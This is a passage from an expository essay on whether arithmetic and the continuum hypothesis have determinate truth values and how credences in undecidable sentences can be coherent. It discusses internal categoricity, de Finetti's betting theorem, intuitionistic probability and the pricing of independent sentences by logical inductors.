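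We define a function f that takes red zero to blue zero, and takes the red successor of x to the blue successor of f(x). Induction on the red numbers shows that f never takes two red numbers to the same blue number. Induction on the blue numbers shows that f reaches all of them, because it reaches blue zero, and if it reaches y, it also reaches the blue successor of y. The function also preserves addition and multiplication, so the two systems are copies of each other. A sentence of arithmetic is therefore true of the red numbers if and only if it is true of the blue ones. Anyone who speaks this language and accepts Con(PA) for the red numbers has to accept it for the blue numbers.

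This result is called internal categoricity because we prove it inside the language instead of surveying models from outside. Tim Button and Sean Walsh have also used such results to defend the determinacy of arithmetic. But the nonstandard models might reappear when two people speak different languages. *Arithmetical pluralism and the objectivity of syntax* (Picollo and Waxman 2024) develops an objection of Field's using two speakers, Alpha and Beta, who each have their own word for "number".

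Alpha can define a function f from her numbers to Beta's and show that it is one-to-one. To show that f reaches all of Beta's numbers, she needs to apply Beta's induction axiom to the property of being reached from one of Alpha's numbers. Beta therefore needs a word that applies to exactly Alpha's numbers. But if Beta's numbers continue beyond all of Alpha's, his translation of her word "number" will also cover the extra elements. Alpha can't assume that Beta has the right word unless she already knows that his numbers match hers.

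Parsons replied that people normally take each other's words at face value, at least until they disagree about the principles of arithmetic. Picollo and Waxman point out that Alpha and Beta do disagree if one accepts Con(PA) as an axiom and the other accepts its negation. Cheng also concludes that the theorem will persuade only people already willing to combine the two languages.

### Definite numbers and definite truths

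Feferman inferred from the clarity of our conception of the numbers that every arithmetical sentence is definite. Hamkins and Yang (2013) question this inference in *Satisfaction is not absolute*. They prove that if ZFC is consistent, it has two models with the same natural numbers, addition and multiplication such that a certain arithmetical sentence is true according to one model and false according to the other.

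The models in Hamkins and Yang's theorem disagree about the truth of an arithmetical "sentence", even though it refers only to numbers and operations that they share. This is possible because the shared numbers include nonstandard elements, some of which the models treat as codes of sentences. These "sentences" have nonstandard lengths, so nobody could write them down. The models agree about Con(ZFC), the twin prime conjecture and every other sentence of ordinary length.

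An earlier theorem by Stanisław Krajewski helps to explain how this happens. In a model of PA, the codes of the sentences that are to count as true form a collection that has to obey the usual rules. For example, it contains "A and B" exactly when it contains both A and B. If the rules always allowed only one collection, a theorem of Evert Beth would let us define truth for the model with a formula of arithmetic. Alfred Tarski proved that no such formula exists, so some models have two different collections that both obey the rules.

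Hamkins and Yang conclude that believing in definite arithmetical truth is a further commitment, beyond believing in definite numbers. Feferman could reply that if the numbers are just 0, 1, 2 and so on, all sentences have ordinary lengths, and we can prove by induction on length that any two collections of true sentences agree. But this proof relies on open-ended induction, as Parsons's argument does, because it applies induction to the word "true", which isn't in the language of arithmetic. The theorem gives someone who accepts open-ended induction and thinks that "finite" has a definite meaning little reason to doubt that arithmetical truth is definite.

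### What could make "finite" definite

Warren and Waxman think that if arithmetic is determinate, something must explain why. Our words get their meanings from how we use them and from our connections with the world. But we don't interact with numbers, and Warren and Waxman argue that a scientific account of language can't rely on abstract objects to explain what words mean, even if such objects exist.

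They also argue that our use of arithmetical language isn't enough to give every arithmetical sentence a truth value. They assume that a computer could in principle do anything a human mind can, so it could list every sentence of arithmetic that our practice settles. If the list is consistent, Gödel's first theorem implies that it leaves out both some sentence and its negation, whatever new axioms we adopt.

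Someone who could follow the "omega rule" would escape this argument. The rule lets us conclude that every number has a property once we have proved it separately for 0, 1, 2, and so on. Together with a few simple axioms, it settles every sentence of arithmetic. But each use of the rule requires infinitely many premises, and most philosophers doubt that anyone can follow it.

Defenders of open-ended induction can instead argue that our practice settles more than we can derive. They commit themselves to induction for every predicate that anyone might introduce in future, and no list of axioms in our present language fully captures that commitment. Critics reply that the commitment amounts to part of second-order logic, so Weston's objection applies again, since we need to know what "every predicate" covers. Warren and Waxman say only that their argument may be sound.

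Field hoped that physics could give "finite" a definite meaning. Suppose that time goes on forever, and consider collections of events that have a first and a last event, with at least a second between any two. Suppose also that all such collections are finite, and that there is no limit to how large they can be. Then there are finitely many Xs if and only if we can pair each X with a different event in one of these collections. Field argued that if "event" and "second" have definite meanings, so does "finite". The natural numbers are then the numbers with only finitely many predecessors, which rules out nonstandard ones.

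Franzen objected that the assumption about time already uses the word "finite", so anyone who finds that word indeterminate won't know what the assumption means. Field (1998), in *Franzen on "which undecidables have determinate truth value"*, agreed that he couldn't convince such a person. He was writing for people who are sure that "finite" is determinate but puzzled about how it could be. Parsons wondered why physical concepts should rule out nonstandard models if mathematical concepts can't. Field's proposal also makes the truth values of some arithmetical sentences depend on whether time is infinite. Warren and Waxman add that extending it to set theory would require implausibly strong assumptions about the universe.

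### Independence as a claim about numbers

If none of these explanations works, we might consider denying truth values to sentences that our theories leave open. This could affect claims of independence too, because when we call S independent of T, we assert something that T itself leaves open. We assert in part that T does not prove S, which is a Pi-1 sentence of arithmetic because it means that no number codes a proof of S in T. If T is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, T can't prove this sentence, because T would then prove its own consistency.

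Koellner uses this point against Hans Reichenbach, who wrote in 1924 that mathematical axioms are neither true nor false and that we can investigate only questions such as whether they are consistent. These questions belong to arithmetic, so Reichenbach can't say they have true answers while denying that arithmetic has any truths.

Anyone who thinks that there is always a fact about what a theory proves is committed to determinacy for Pi-1 and Sigma-1 sentences. But some claims about proofs are more complex. For example, PA is 1-consistent if, for every proof in PA of a Sigma-1 sentence, there is a number that makes the sentence true, and this is a Pi-2 claim. Picollo and Waxman note that claims about proofs can be as complex as any in arithmetic, so it is hard to limit determinacy to Pi-1 and Sigma-1 sentences. This argument doesn't extend to CH, however. Forcing can change the truth value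 of CH without changing any arithmetical truth, so if ZFC is consistent, it can't prove that CH is equivalent to a claim about proofs.

In *Simpson's query on my response to Silver*, Field considers resisting by supposing that "finite" is only as definite as the strongest theory we accept, M, makes it. A sentence that M leaves open then has no determinate truth value. If M proves that ZFC is consistent, it also proves that CH is independent of ZFC, so that independence counts as a determinate fact. The problem arises only for claims about M itself. If M is 1-consistent, it never settles whether a sentence it leaves open is independent of M, so on Field's hypothesis no sentence is determinately independent of M. The hypothesis doesn't contradict itself, but nobody could give a determinate example of a sentence to which it applies.

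Charles Silver asked Field about Goldbach's conjecture, which must be true if PA can't decide it. According to Podnieks (1998), Paul Lévy had used the same reasoning about Fermat's last theorem in 1926. Field replied that the reasoning fails if "finite" is indeterminate, because checking the genuine numbers wouldn't guarantee that the conjecture is determinately true of all numbers. Stephen Simpson (1998) objected that a proof of undecidability would itself prove every case of the conjecture at once. Simpson seems to be right if the proof uses only principles we accept, because those principles would then prove Goldbach's conjecture and so make it determinately true even on Field's hypothesis. Field's doubt remains for any sentence that is undecidable in PA but that we can't prove to be undecidable.

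Jared Warren offers the pluralist a different reply, using the example of Martians who accept PA together with the negation of Con(PA). Their sentence looks like our claim that PA is inconsistent, but it might mean something else, because their "numbers" might include elements that don't code real proofs. We could then treat consistency as a matter of fact and still say that the Martians' arithmetic is true in their language.

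Picollo and Waxman argue that this doesn't work if the Martians can also talk directly about strings of symbols. Their theory of strings will include a form of induction, since every string comes from the empty string by adding one symbol at a time. We can then use Parsons's argument with numbers in place of the red system and strings in place of the blue one. It follows that the Martians' claim about numbers is equivalent to a claim, in their own language of strings, that there is a proof of a contradiction in PA. So a pluralist about arithmetic has to be a pluralist about proofs too. Picollo and Waxman think this position is coherent, provided that a language's arithmetic and its theory of proofs vary together.

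A formalist, who thinks mathematics is about manipulating symbols, may not want to go that far. Chow (2020), in *Logic/Syntax versus Arithmetic*, argues that anyone who can make sense of infinitely many formulas without abstract objects can make sense of infinitely many numbers in the same way. Alan Weir, a formalist, agreed. This form of formalism rejects mathematical objects but may still allow every arithmetical sentence to have a truth value.

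Instead of saying that CH is independent of ZFC, a stricter formalist could say only that mathematicians have proved "if ZFC is consistent, CH is independent of it". We can check that proof line by line, so accepting it doesn't require truth values for sentences that no proof settles. Such a formalist could also accept Kanovei's prediction that nobody will find a contradiction in ZFC. But they couldn't say that there is a fact about whether the 215-state machine runs forever, even though there is a fact about what it does at each step.

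## Bets that may never be settled, and the case for coherent credences

A formalist may deny that there is a fact about whether the 215-state machine runs forever and still feel much surer that it does than that it halts. Whether this feeling can be a credence depends on what credences are. The arguments for the laws of probability, most of which involve bets, determine whether the feeling has to obey those laws.

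### What a credence is

Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the subjective theory of probability, defined credences as prices. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a sentence S is true and nothing otherwise. A bookmaker must post a price for the ticket, and a gambler then decides whether to buy tickets from him or sell them to him at that price. If the price is too high, the bookmaker may have to buy at a loss, and if it is too low, he may have to sell at a loss. He does best to post the price at which he is equally willing to buy and sell, and this price is his credence in S. Flaminio, Godo and Hosni (2014) state the rules of this game in *On the logical structure of de Finetti's notion of event*. The bookmaker can't refuse a bet, because a refusal would hide what he believes, and the sums must be small, so that an extra dollar is always worth about the same to him.

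Frank Ramsey, who independently had the idea of using bets to measure credences, thought of a credence as a readiness to act. Douven, Horsten and Romeijn mention in *Probabilist Antirealism* (2010) that Ramsey could even imagine a "psychogalvanometer", an instrument that would measure credences directly. On this view, a person can have a credence in CH even if nobody ever offers a bet on it.

A bet can also change the credence it is meant to measure. *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* points out that someone's credence in a sentence can differ from her credence, given the chance to bet on it, that it would be true if she did. Betting on Con(ZFC) can't make ZFC consistent, but a logician who offers to sell tickets on it very cheaply may have found a contradiction, so the offer is a reason for doubt.

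A credence might instead be an estimate of a sentence's truth value, counting true as 1 and false as 0. A credence of 0.9 in S would then be an estimate of S's truth value, much as 2.4 might be an estimate of how many children a couple will have. This account causes the most trouble for someone who thinks CH has no truth value, because on their view there is no number to estimate. Other philosophers doubt that any definition works and treat credence as a basic concept that a theory of belief and decision needs but that can't be reduced to anything else. That lets anyone have a credence in CH, but it doesn't explain why the credence should obey the laws of probability.

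### Tickets that never pay

A bet on CH may never pay out, because CH can be neither proved nor disproved from ZFC. De Finetti did not consider such a bet proper, because he required bettors to fix in advance the circumstances that would verify or disprove the event. *The World According to De Finetti* (2009), a talk about his views, reports that he applied the familiar rules of coherence only to sets of credences that someone could in principle verify together.

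Flaminio and colleagues turn this requirement into a formal theory. They call a sentence inaccessible if the bettors can never reach a state of knowledge that decides it. Their example is a claim, S, about exactly how many raindrops fell on Russell Square in London last winter. A buyer of a ticket on S would never get anything back, so the only coherent price is 0. The same is true of a ticket on not-S. But "S or not-S" is a logical truth and has price 1, while the prices of S and not-S add up to 0, so these prices aren't probabilities.

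A ticket on exactly how many raindrops fell may have a price of 0 because no one can settle the bet, but there is surely a fact about the number. A price of 0 therefore doesn't mean that a sentence lacks a truth value. Even a realist who gives the continuum hypothesis a credence of 0.5 would pay nothing for a ticket that pays only if the hypothesis is proved from ZFC. The problem of unsettled bets affects realists and their opponents alike, and it shows only that the price of an actual ticket can be a poor guide to credence.

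Flaminio and colleagues also discuss the sentence "this machine will stop". They appeal to the undecidability of the halting problem, but that result shows only that no single program gives the right answer for every machine. We can prove that many particular machines never stop. Their example does fit the 215-state machine if the bet can be settled only by running the machine or finding a proof in ZFC. The bettors could then confirm that the machine halts but not that it runs forever, so the theory gives the sentence no price.

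We could try refunding the price of any ticket that nobody ever settles. De Finetti used such bets to explain conditional statements. Baratgin (2021) explains in *Discovering Early de Finetti Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals* that a bet on "if A, then B" is called off when A is false, and the conditional then has a third value, "void". With the refund, the fair price of a ticket on S is the buyer's credence in S given that someone settles it.

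For Con(ZFC), this price is useless as a measure of credence. If only the discovery of a contradiction can settle the sentence, a buyer will either lose her money or get it back, so even a mathematician whose credence is 0.9 should pay nothing. For CH, if ZFC is consistent and only proofs from ZFC count, the buyer always gets her money back, so any price is as good as any other.

### De Finetti's theorem

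De Finetti's argument for coherence asks what tickets would pay under each possible assignment of truth values, and it doesn't require anyone to find out which assignment is correct. Take a finite list of sentences A₁, …, Aₙ, and let bᵢ be the bookmaker's price for Aᵢ. A valuation v gives each sentence the value 1 (true) or 0 (false). The gambler chooses a number sᵢ for each sentence, buying that many tickets from the bookmaker if sᵢ is positive and selling them to him if it is negative. The bookmaker ends up with

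s₁(b₁ − v(A₁)) + … + sₙ(bₙ − v(Aₙ)).

The bookmaker faces a sure loss if the gambler can make this sum negative in every admissible valuation. De Finetti proved that the bookmaker avoids sure loss exactly when his prices are a weighted average of the admissible valuations. That is, we can give the valuations nonnegative weights that add up to 1, so that each price bᵢ is the total weight of the valuations in which Aᵢ is true.

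One half of the proof is short. If the prices are a weighted average of the valuations, we can average the bookmaker's result using the same weights. The average payout on each ticket equals its price, so his average result is 0 and he can't lose money under every valuation.

To prove the other half, we treat the list of prices as a point b in n-dimensional space and each valuation as another point. The weighted averages of the valuations form a solid shape without dents or holes. If b is outside this shape, let c be the nearest point in it. The gambler chooses the stakes sᵢ = cᵢ − bᵢ. Because c is the nearest point, the bookmaker loses at least the square of the distance between b and c under every valuation.

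Suppose a bookmaker has credence 0.6 in an independent sentence S and 0.6 in its negation. In every completion, exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the valuations are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their weighted averages form the line between them, and the nearest point on it to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5). Both stakes are therefore −0.1, so the gambler should sell the bookmaker equal numbers of both tickets. If he sells one of each, the bookmaker pays $1.20 for a pair worth $1.00 in every completion.

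If we take the completions of a theory as the admissible valuations, de Finetti's weighted averages match the probability distributions over models in Gaifman's theorem, and a single independent sentence can again have any price from 0 to 1. The proof depends on which completions there are but doesn't assume that one of them is actual, so a realist and Hamkins can both use the theorem. A realist thinks one completion is correct and the others are wrong, even though the axioms don't rule them out, while Hamkins could think of each as describing a different universe of sets.

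A loss in every completion can matter even if CH has no truth value and nobody ever pays out on the individual tickets, because the bookmaker can lose money without an answer about CH. The pair of tickets is worth $1 in every completion, so an exchange could swap the pair for a dollar today without deciding which ticket wins, leaving the bookmaker $0.20 poorer. For a more complicated bundle, the exchange could pay the most that the bundle is worth in any completion, and the bookmaker would still lose money. Logical inductors similarly value a trader's shares under every assignment not yet ruled out.

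Ramsey thought that the deeper fault in such prices was inconsistency. A person whose credences broke the laws of probability would choose differently when the same options were described differently. The bookmaker values two tickets at $1.20 when we offer them separately, but at $1.00 when we offer them together as a guaranteed dollar. This criticism applies even if nobody ever trades with him. It assumes that exactly one of the tickets wins, which Field could accept even for CH.

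### Accuracy without a bookmaker

De Finetti later came to think that betting belongs to game theory, because each side may be wrong about what the other knows. He replaced the gambler with a penalty. For each sentence, a person pays the square of the difference between her stated credence and the truth value. If her real credence is p and she states x, she expects to pay

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²,

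which is smallest when x = p. She therefore has a reason to be honest, and no opponent with inside information can take advantage of her.

With credences of 0.6 in both S and not-S, her total penalty is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 in every completion. If she changed both credences to 0.5, it would be 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, again in every completion. Philosophers say the second pair of credences dominates the first because it is more accurate whatever the truth is.

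We can see why this always works by using c, the same nearest point that determined the gambler's stakes. If b is outside the shape, moving from b to c reduces the squared distance to every valuation by at least the squared distance between b and c, which is 0.02 here. If b is a weighted average of the valuations, no other credences dominate it. Under the same weights, b has the lowest average penalty, so any alternative does worse in at least one valuation.

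This argument also needs a set of valuations but doesn't require knowing which is actual. However, it assumes that credences should be close to the truth, which is harder to apply to CH if there is no truth about CH. A pluralist can reply that credences of 0.5 and 0.5 in CH and its negation are more accurate than 0.6 and 0.6 however we make the word "set" precise, so they are determinately more accurate. This won't persuade someone who sees no value in being close to a completion that isn't uniquely correct. The exchange that swaps pairs of tickets for dollars gives that person a better reason to be coherent. Accuracy also gives the pluralist no reason to prefer a credence of 0.9 in CH to one of 0.5, since 0.9 is closer to CH's truth value in some completions and further from it in others.

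### Tickets that pay on proof

The arguments so far assume that each valuation makes either S or not-S true. If a ticket pays only when someone proves its sentence, the tickets on S and not-S may both pay nothing. A bookmaker who prices each ticket at 0.6 still loses, because he pays $1.20 for a pair worth at most $1.00. If he prices each at 0.3, a gambler can buy both for $0.60 and, on the classical assumption, collect a dollar. But if the tickets pay only on proof, she may collect nothing, so the bookmaker no longer faces a sure loss.

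In *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability*, Weatherson (2003) develops a theory for bets that may never be settled. His example is a bet about who committed a murder that nobody may ever solve. The prize earns interest from the day of the bet, so a delay costs the winner nothing, but it still makes sense to offer less than 50 cents for each side. Gilbert Harman had noticed the same thing in 1983, and added that replying with the usual sure-loss argument would beg the question, because that argument relies on "S or not-S" being a logical truth.

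Intuitionistic logic does not make this assumption. An intuitionist asserts "A or B" only when able to prove A or prove B, and asserts "not-A" when A leads to a contradiction. Weatherson states laws of probability that we can combine with either logic:

- If A is a logical falsehood, Pr(A) = 0.
- If A is a logical truth, Pr(A) = 1.
- If A entails B, Pr(A) is no greater than Pr(B).
- Pr(A) + Pr(B) = Pr(A or B) + Pr(A and B).

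In classical logic, "A or not-A" is a logical truth and "A and not-A" is a logical falsehood, so the additivity law, Pr(A) + Pr(B) = Pr(A or B) + Pr(A and B), gives Pr(A) + Pr(not-A) = 1. In intuitionistic logic, "A and not-A" still has probability 0, but "A or not-A" can have any probability from 0 to 1, so the credences in A and not-A can sum to less than 1.

Weatherson gives a betting argument for these laws. He imagines a branching tree of stages of knowledge, where a ticket on a sentence pays once the bettors reach a stage at which they know the sentence. A ticket on "A or B" pays exactly when a ticket on A or a ticket on B does. At every stage, tickets on A and B together pay as much as tickets on "A or B" and "A and B", so a consistent person values the two pairs equally. He shows that a person's values never conflict with guaranteed payouts in this way if and only if her credences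 obey the laws in their intuitionistic form. He assumes that the value of several tickets is the sum of their separate values, which he admits is unrealistic.

Suppose we give a weight of 0.3 to stages at which someone has proved S, 0.2 to stages at which someone has refuted it, and 0.5 to stages at which both outcomes remain possible. The probability of S is then 0.3, of not-S 0.2, and of "S or not-S" 0.5. We can no longer work out the probability of not-S from the probability of S alone.

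We also lose reasoning by cases. If a mathematician derives T from S and also from not-S, a classical reasoner becomes certain of T. The intuitionistic laws require only that T be at least as probable as "S or not-S", so with these weights they allow a credence in T as low as 0.5.

The laws in this form don't suit someone who thinks that CH is neither true nor false. In intuitionistic logic, "neither S nor not-S" is a contradiction, so it must have probability 0. An intuitionist can decline to assert that CH is true or false, but can't give any credence to the claim that it is neither. (Field has his own proposal for sentences without determinate truth values, which also allows the credences in S and not-S to add up to less than 1.)

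A realist can accept all of Weatherson's prices without changing her credences in S and not-S. She interprets 0.3 as an ordinary credence that someone will prove S, 0.2 as one that someone will refute S, and the missing 0.5 as her credence that nobody will do either. A verificationist would object that S means only that S has a proof. So the case for intuitionistic credences depends on a theory of what mathematical sentences mean, and the fact that some bets never pay doesn't establish that theory.

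Weatherson points out that the usual arguments for coherence all assume classical reasoning, including James Joyce's 1998 argument, which doesn't use bets. Williams (2016), in *Probability and nonclassical logic*, holds that anyone who questions classical logic must also question standard probability theory, and mentions anti-realism as one motive for doing so. But not all anti-realists give up classical logic. According to Douven and colleagues, Charles Peirce kept it, and so did Hilary Putnam during his anti-realist period. Such anti-realists can still use the completions as the admissible valuations, so de Finetti's argument works for them.

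### Defining truth by credences

Peirce thought of truth as the opinion on which all investigators will eventually agree. Douven, Horsten and Romeijn make this precise by defining truth in terms of credences. Their agents begin with coherent credences, giving 0 only to logical falsehoods and 1 only to logical truths, and update by the standard rule. An observation report is true if any agent in good enough circumstances would be certain of it. A simple theoretical sentence is true if every agent's credence in it approaches 1 as true evidence accumulates. It is false if every agent's credence approaches 0, and indeterminate otherwise.

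This definition would be circular if having a credence in S meant having a credence that S is true. Douven and colleagues reply that we can define a credence as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if S, without using the word "true". But a bookmaker who has sold a ticket that pays "if CH" still doesn't know when to pay. Douven and colleagues also say that credences might turn out to be measurable brain states, which would avoid this difficulty.

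The definition is designed for the language of empirical science and requires every object to have a name. Each natural number has a numeral, but there are only countably many names and uncountably many real numbers, so the definition doesn't apply to the continuum hypothesis (CH) as set theorists understand it. We could replace the universe of sets with a countable model, but whether CH is true would then depend on which model we chose.

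In arithmetic, we can count the results of calculations as evidence. Douven and colleagues offer several ways to extend the definition to complex sentences. Two of them build a sentence's truth value from the truth values of simpler sentences, so that "every number is F" is true if "n is F" is true for each numeral n. Every arithmetical sentence then gets the truth value it has in the standard model. But the rule refers to all the numerals, and anyone who doubts that "natural number" has a definite meaning will have the same doubt about "numeral". The credences contribute only the truth of individual calculations, which hardly anyone disputes.

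Another option is to apply the test of limiting credences directly to complex sentences, but this goes wrong in an example found by Timothy Williamson. After observing that the first t objects are all F, an agent has a credence of only 2/(t + 3) that the next one is F, which is 0.02 after 97 objects. Every object turns out to be F, so she eventually becomes certain of each case, but her credence in "everything is F" approaches 0. If all the agents were like this, each "n is F" would be true by this test and "everything is F" would be false.

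Douven and colleagues think an anti-realist could accept this result, but it is harder to accept in arithmetic. If the agents treated possible contradictions in ZFC in the same way, Con(ZFC) would count as false even though no number codes a contradiction. Stricter rules of rationality might exclude such agents, but *Probabilist Antirealism* doesn't propose any.

Rational agents may also never agree. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved in 1982 that, under certain conditions, credences almost surely converge to the truth values of sentences. Their theorem presupposes the ordinary, realist notion of truth and requires evidence that can distinguish between different models. Calculations can't distinguish Cohen's models M and N, because the two have the same arithmetic. Suppose one agent starts with a credence of 0.3 in CH and another with 0.7. If both think calculations are irrelevant to CH, they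 will never converge. By the direct test, CH would then be indeterminate, which many pluralists would welcome. The order in which evidence arrives can also change which sentences are true on this definition, although Douven and colleagues say this shouldn't worry an anti-realist.

An anti-realist might define mathematical truth in terms of the credences of agents who are stipulated to be coherent. Even if this definition works, it can't explain why credences should be coherent, because it already assumes that the agents are. The anti-realist still needs an argument like de Finetti's, and has to decide which valuations are admissible before any sentence has a truth value.

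## How a logical inductor prices a sentence that is never settled

De Finetti's argument requires a set of admissible valuations, so even someone who thinks that no valuation is the true one has to say which are admissible. In Garrabrant and colleagues' theory of logical induction, a valuation (an assignment of truth values to sentences) is admissible until a proof rules it out, so the set shrinks as more theorems are proved.

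Coherence requires certainty about every theorem, so de Finetti's gambler can make a sure profit from anyone who hasn't worked out some digit of pi. Garrabrant and colleagues limit the gambler to a reasonable amount of computing time. They allow the bookmaker to make mistakes, as long as no such gambler can go on profiting from them forever.

### Worlds, prices and traders

A deductive process is a program that produces a finite set of sentences each day, always including those of the day before. On day n, for example, it might list every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

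A world is any assignment of true or false to all the sentences of the language. A world is open on day n if it makes true every sentence the process has produced by day n and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". For instance, "A and B" must be true exactly when A and B both are. These rules treat a sentence that begins with "every" or "some" as a single unit, so truth tables are enough to check which combinations of truth values are still possible for a given list of sentences. But this also means that a world in which "every number is even" and "3 is odd" are both true can stay open until the process produces a sentence that connects the two claims. If the process eventually produces all the theorems of PA, the worlds that stay open forever are the completions of PA.

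On each day, a logical inductor gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1. A share in a sentence S is worth $1 in worlds where S is true and nothing in the others. A trader is a program that decides how many shares to buy or sell each day, given all the prices up to and including that day's. It can trade fractions of a share, and its computing time on day n can't grow faster than some fixed power of n.

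A trader's orders must also change only slightly when prices change slightly. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. Traders should buy it below that price and sell it otherwise. If a trader switched suddenly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable. A trader that changes its orders gradually has to pass through a stable price, where it neither buys nor sells.

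### What counts as exploiting the prices

At the end of each day, we can work out what a trader's cash and shares are worth in each open world. The trader exploits the prices if these values, taken over all days and all open worlds, have a lower limit but no upper limit. If Tᵢ stands for the trades of day i, and W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) for the net value in world W of all the trades up to day n, the values in question are

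{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, … and W is open on day n }.

A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits in this sense.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. If the process first produces the sentence on day 100, the trader could be down $49.50 on day 99, because some open worlds still make the sentence false. From day 100 on, every share is worth $1 in every open world, so the trader gains 50 cents on each share it has bought or goes on to buy. Its losses never exceed $49.50 and its gains have no limit, so it exploits the prices.

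Suppose the price of Con(PA) is always 60 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If PA is consistent, Con(PA) is true in the standard model, so the trader gains 40 cents a day forever in the completion that describes that model. But PA doesn't prove Con(PA), so it also has completions in which Con(PA) is false, and in those the trader loses 60 cents a day forever. Because these losses have no limit, the trader doesn't exploit the prices. The definition of exploitation gives no special weight to the completion that a realist would call the true one.

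A trader can still exploit bad prices for unsettled sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example with two sentences, S and R, where PA proves "S or R" but proves neither S nor R. For a similar pair in set theory, let S be the sentence that there are at most ℵ₂ real numbers, and R the sentence that there are at least ℵ₂. ZFC proves "S or R". It doesn't prove R, because R is false if CH is true, and it doesn't prove S, because Cohen's method with a table of ℵ₃ rows gives a model in which S is false.

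In the example, a trader buys ten shares of S at 20 cents and ten shares of R at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once the process has produced "S or R", every open world makes at least one of the two sentences true:

| Number of real numbers | True sentences | Value of the shares | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℵ₁ | S | $10 | $5 |
| ℵ₂ | S and R | $20 | $15 |
| more than ℵ₂ | R | $10 | $5 |

If the trader can keep buying at these prices, it exploits them, even though no proof will ever settle S or R. The profit doesn't depend on which row is correct, or on whether any row is.

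### Why every price settles down

If the price of CH fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy one share below 40 cents and sell it above 60, without predicting when the swings will come. It would never have more than a dollar at risk, and it would make over 20 cents on each swing. This profit is cash, which is worth the same in every world, so it doesn't matter that ZFC never decides CH.

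If the price of a sentence didn't converge, it would cross some gap between two prices infinitely often, and a trader designed for that gap would exploit it. (In the full proof, the trader has to buy and sell gradually, which makes the proof longer.) So each sentence has a limiting price, whether or not a proof ever settles it.

The limiting prices obey the laws of probability. By a theorem of Gaifman's, we only need to check that theorems have price 1, that refutable sentences have price 0, and that the price of "A or B" is the sum of the prices of A and B if the theory proves that A and B can't both be true. If the limiting price of a theorem were 0.9, a trader could wait for its proof and then buy a share every day, gaining about 10 cents on each share in every open world. If the limiting price of a refutable sentence were above 0, the trader would sell instead.

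The long-run prices of a sentence and its negation must also add up to $1, because otherwise a trader could make a sure profit every day, as de Finetti's gambler does once. If the prices of CH and its negation both converged to 60 cents, a trader who sold one share of each would collect about $1.20 a day for a pair worth $1 in any open world.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes the limiting prices, like any coherent credences, as a probability distribution over the theory's completions. The limiting price of CH, for example, is the total probability of the completions in which CH is true. Before the limit, the prices can violate the laws of probability.

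### Why an independent sentence never reaches 0 or 1

Coherence alone would allow the price of an independent sentence to converge to 0 or 1, but the ban on exploitation rules this out. Suppose the theory doesn't refute S, but the price of S approaches 0. A trader with $1 buys one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, another when it falls below 12.5 cents, and so on. However many shares it buys, it spends less than $1 in total.

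If the price approaches 0, the trader never stops buying. There is always an open world in which S is true, and after 100 purchases the shares are worth $100 in that world. The trader's gains have no upper limit and its losses stay below $1, so it exploits the prices. The limiting price of S must therefore be above 0. If the theory doesn't prove S, the limiting price must also be below 1, by the same argument applied to the negation of S. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property non-dogmatism.

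This argument doesn't keep the price far from 0. If it settles at a tenth of a cent, the trader buys nine shares and then stops. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a lower limit, which depends on how complicated the sentence is. Let κ(S) be the length in bits of the shortest input that makes a certain universal computer print S, and write P∞(S) for the limiting price of S. There is a positive constant C, the same for all sentences, such that every independent sentence S satisfies

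C × 2^(−κ(S)) ≤ P∞(S) ≤ 1 − C × 2^(−κ(S)).

These are called the Occam bounds, because the prices of simpler sentences have to stay further from 0 and 1. The bounds are very weak. If it takes 1,000 bits to specify a sentence, its limiting price only has to differ from 1 by C × 2^(−1000), and 2^(−1000) begins with 301 zeros after the decimal point.

### The limiting price of Con(PA)

A logical inductor over PA is one whose deductive process produces exactly the theorems of PA. If PA is consistent, PA doesn't prove Con(PA), so the limiting price of Con(PA) is below 1. If PA is also 1-consistent, PA doesn't refute Con(PA), so the limiting price is above 0.

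The trader that keeps the price of Con(PA) below 1 buys shares in its negation as they get cheaper. Its gains are unlimited only in worlds where Con(PA) is false. A realist who accepts PA's axioms thinks none of these worlds is the actual one, so the trader wastes up to a dollar. But the definition of exploitation counts gains in any world that has not been ruled out, and these worlds never are. As Garrabrant and colleagues explain, the deductive process never provides evidence against nonstandard numbers.

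Weaker claims about consistency can have a limiting price of 1. If PA is consistent, it can prove that no contradiction has a proof of a million symbols or fewer, by checking every proof up to that length. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the prices of such sentences rise long before anyone could do the checking. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "no proof of a contradiction in PA has f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 1 as n increases. The same holds for ZFC, if ZFC is consistent, even when the deductive process only produces theorems of PA.

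Kanovei's prediction that mathematicians will never run into a contradiction in ZFC resembles these limited claims. Holmes's belief concerns proofs of any length, and the limiting price of the sentence expressing it stays below 1. The remaining probability goes to nonstandard models, as does the coherent mathematician's 0.1 of doubt.

The price also depends on the theory. ZFC proves Con(PA), so an inductor over ZFC gives Con(PA) a limiting price of 1, but its limiting price for Con(ZFC) is below 1.

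### Adding new axioms

An inductor can also move to a stronger theory without starting again. We define the price of A given B in the usual way, as the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B. If the result is more than 1, as it can be when early prices are incoherent, we use 1 instead. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices given B are themselves a logical inductor over the theory with B as an extra axiom.

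We can build a conditional trade out of ordinary ones. Suppose B costs 50 cents and "A and B" costs 40 cents, so the price of A given B is 80 cents. A trader buys one share of "A and B" for 40 cents and sells 0.8 of a share of B, also for 40 cents, so the two trades together cost nothing. If B is false, both shares are worthless. If B is true, the trader owes 80 cents and has a share that is worth $1 if A is true, just as if it had bought A for 80 cents. This is a conditional bet of de Finetti's kind, which is called off if B is false. Any trader that could exploit the conditional prices could therefore use trades like these to exploit the original ones.

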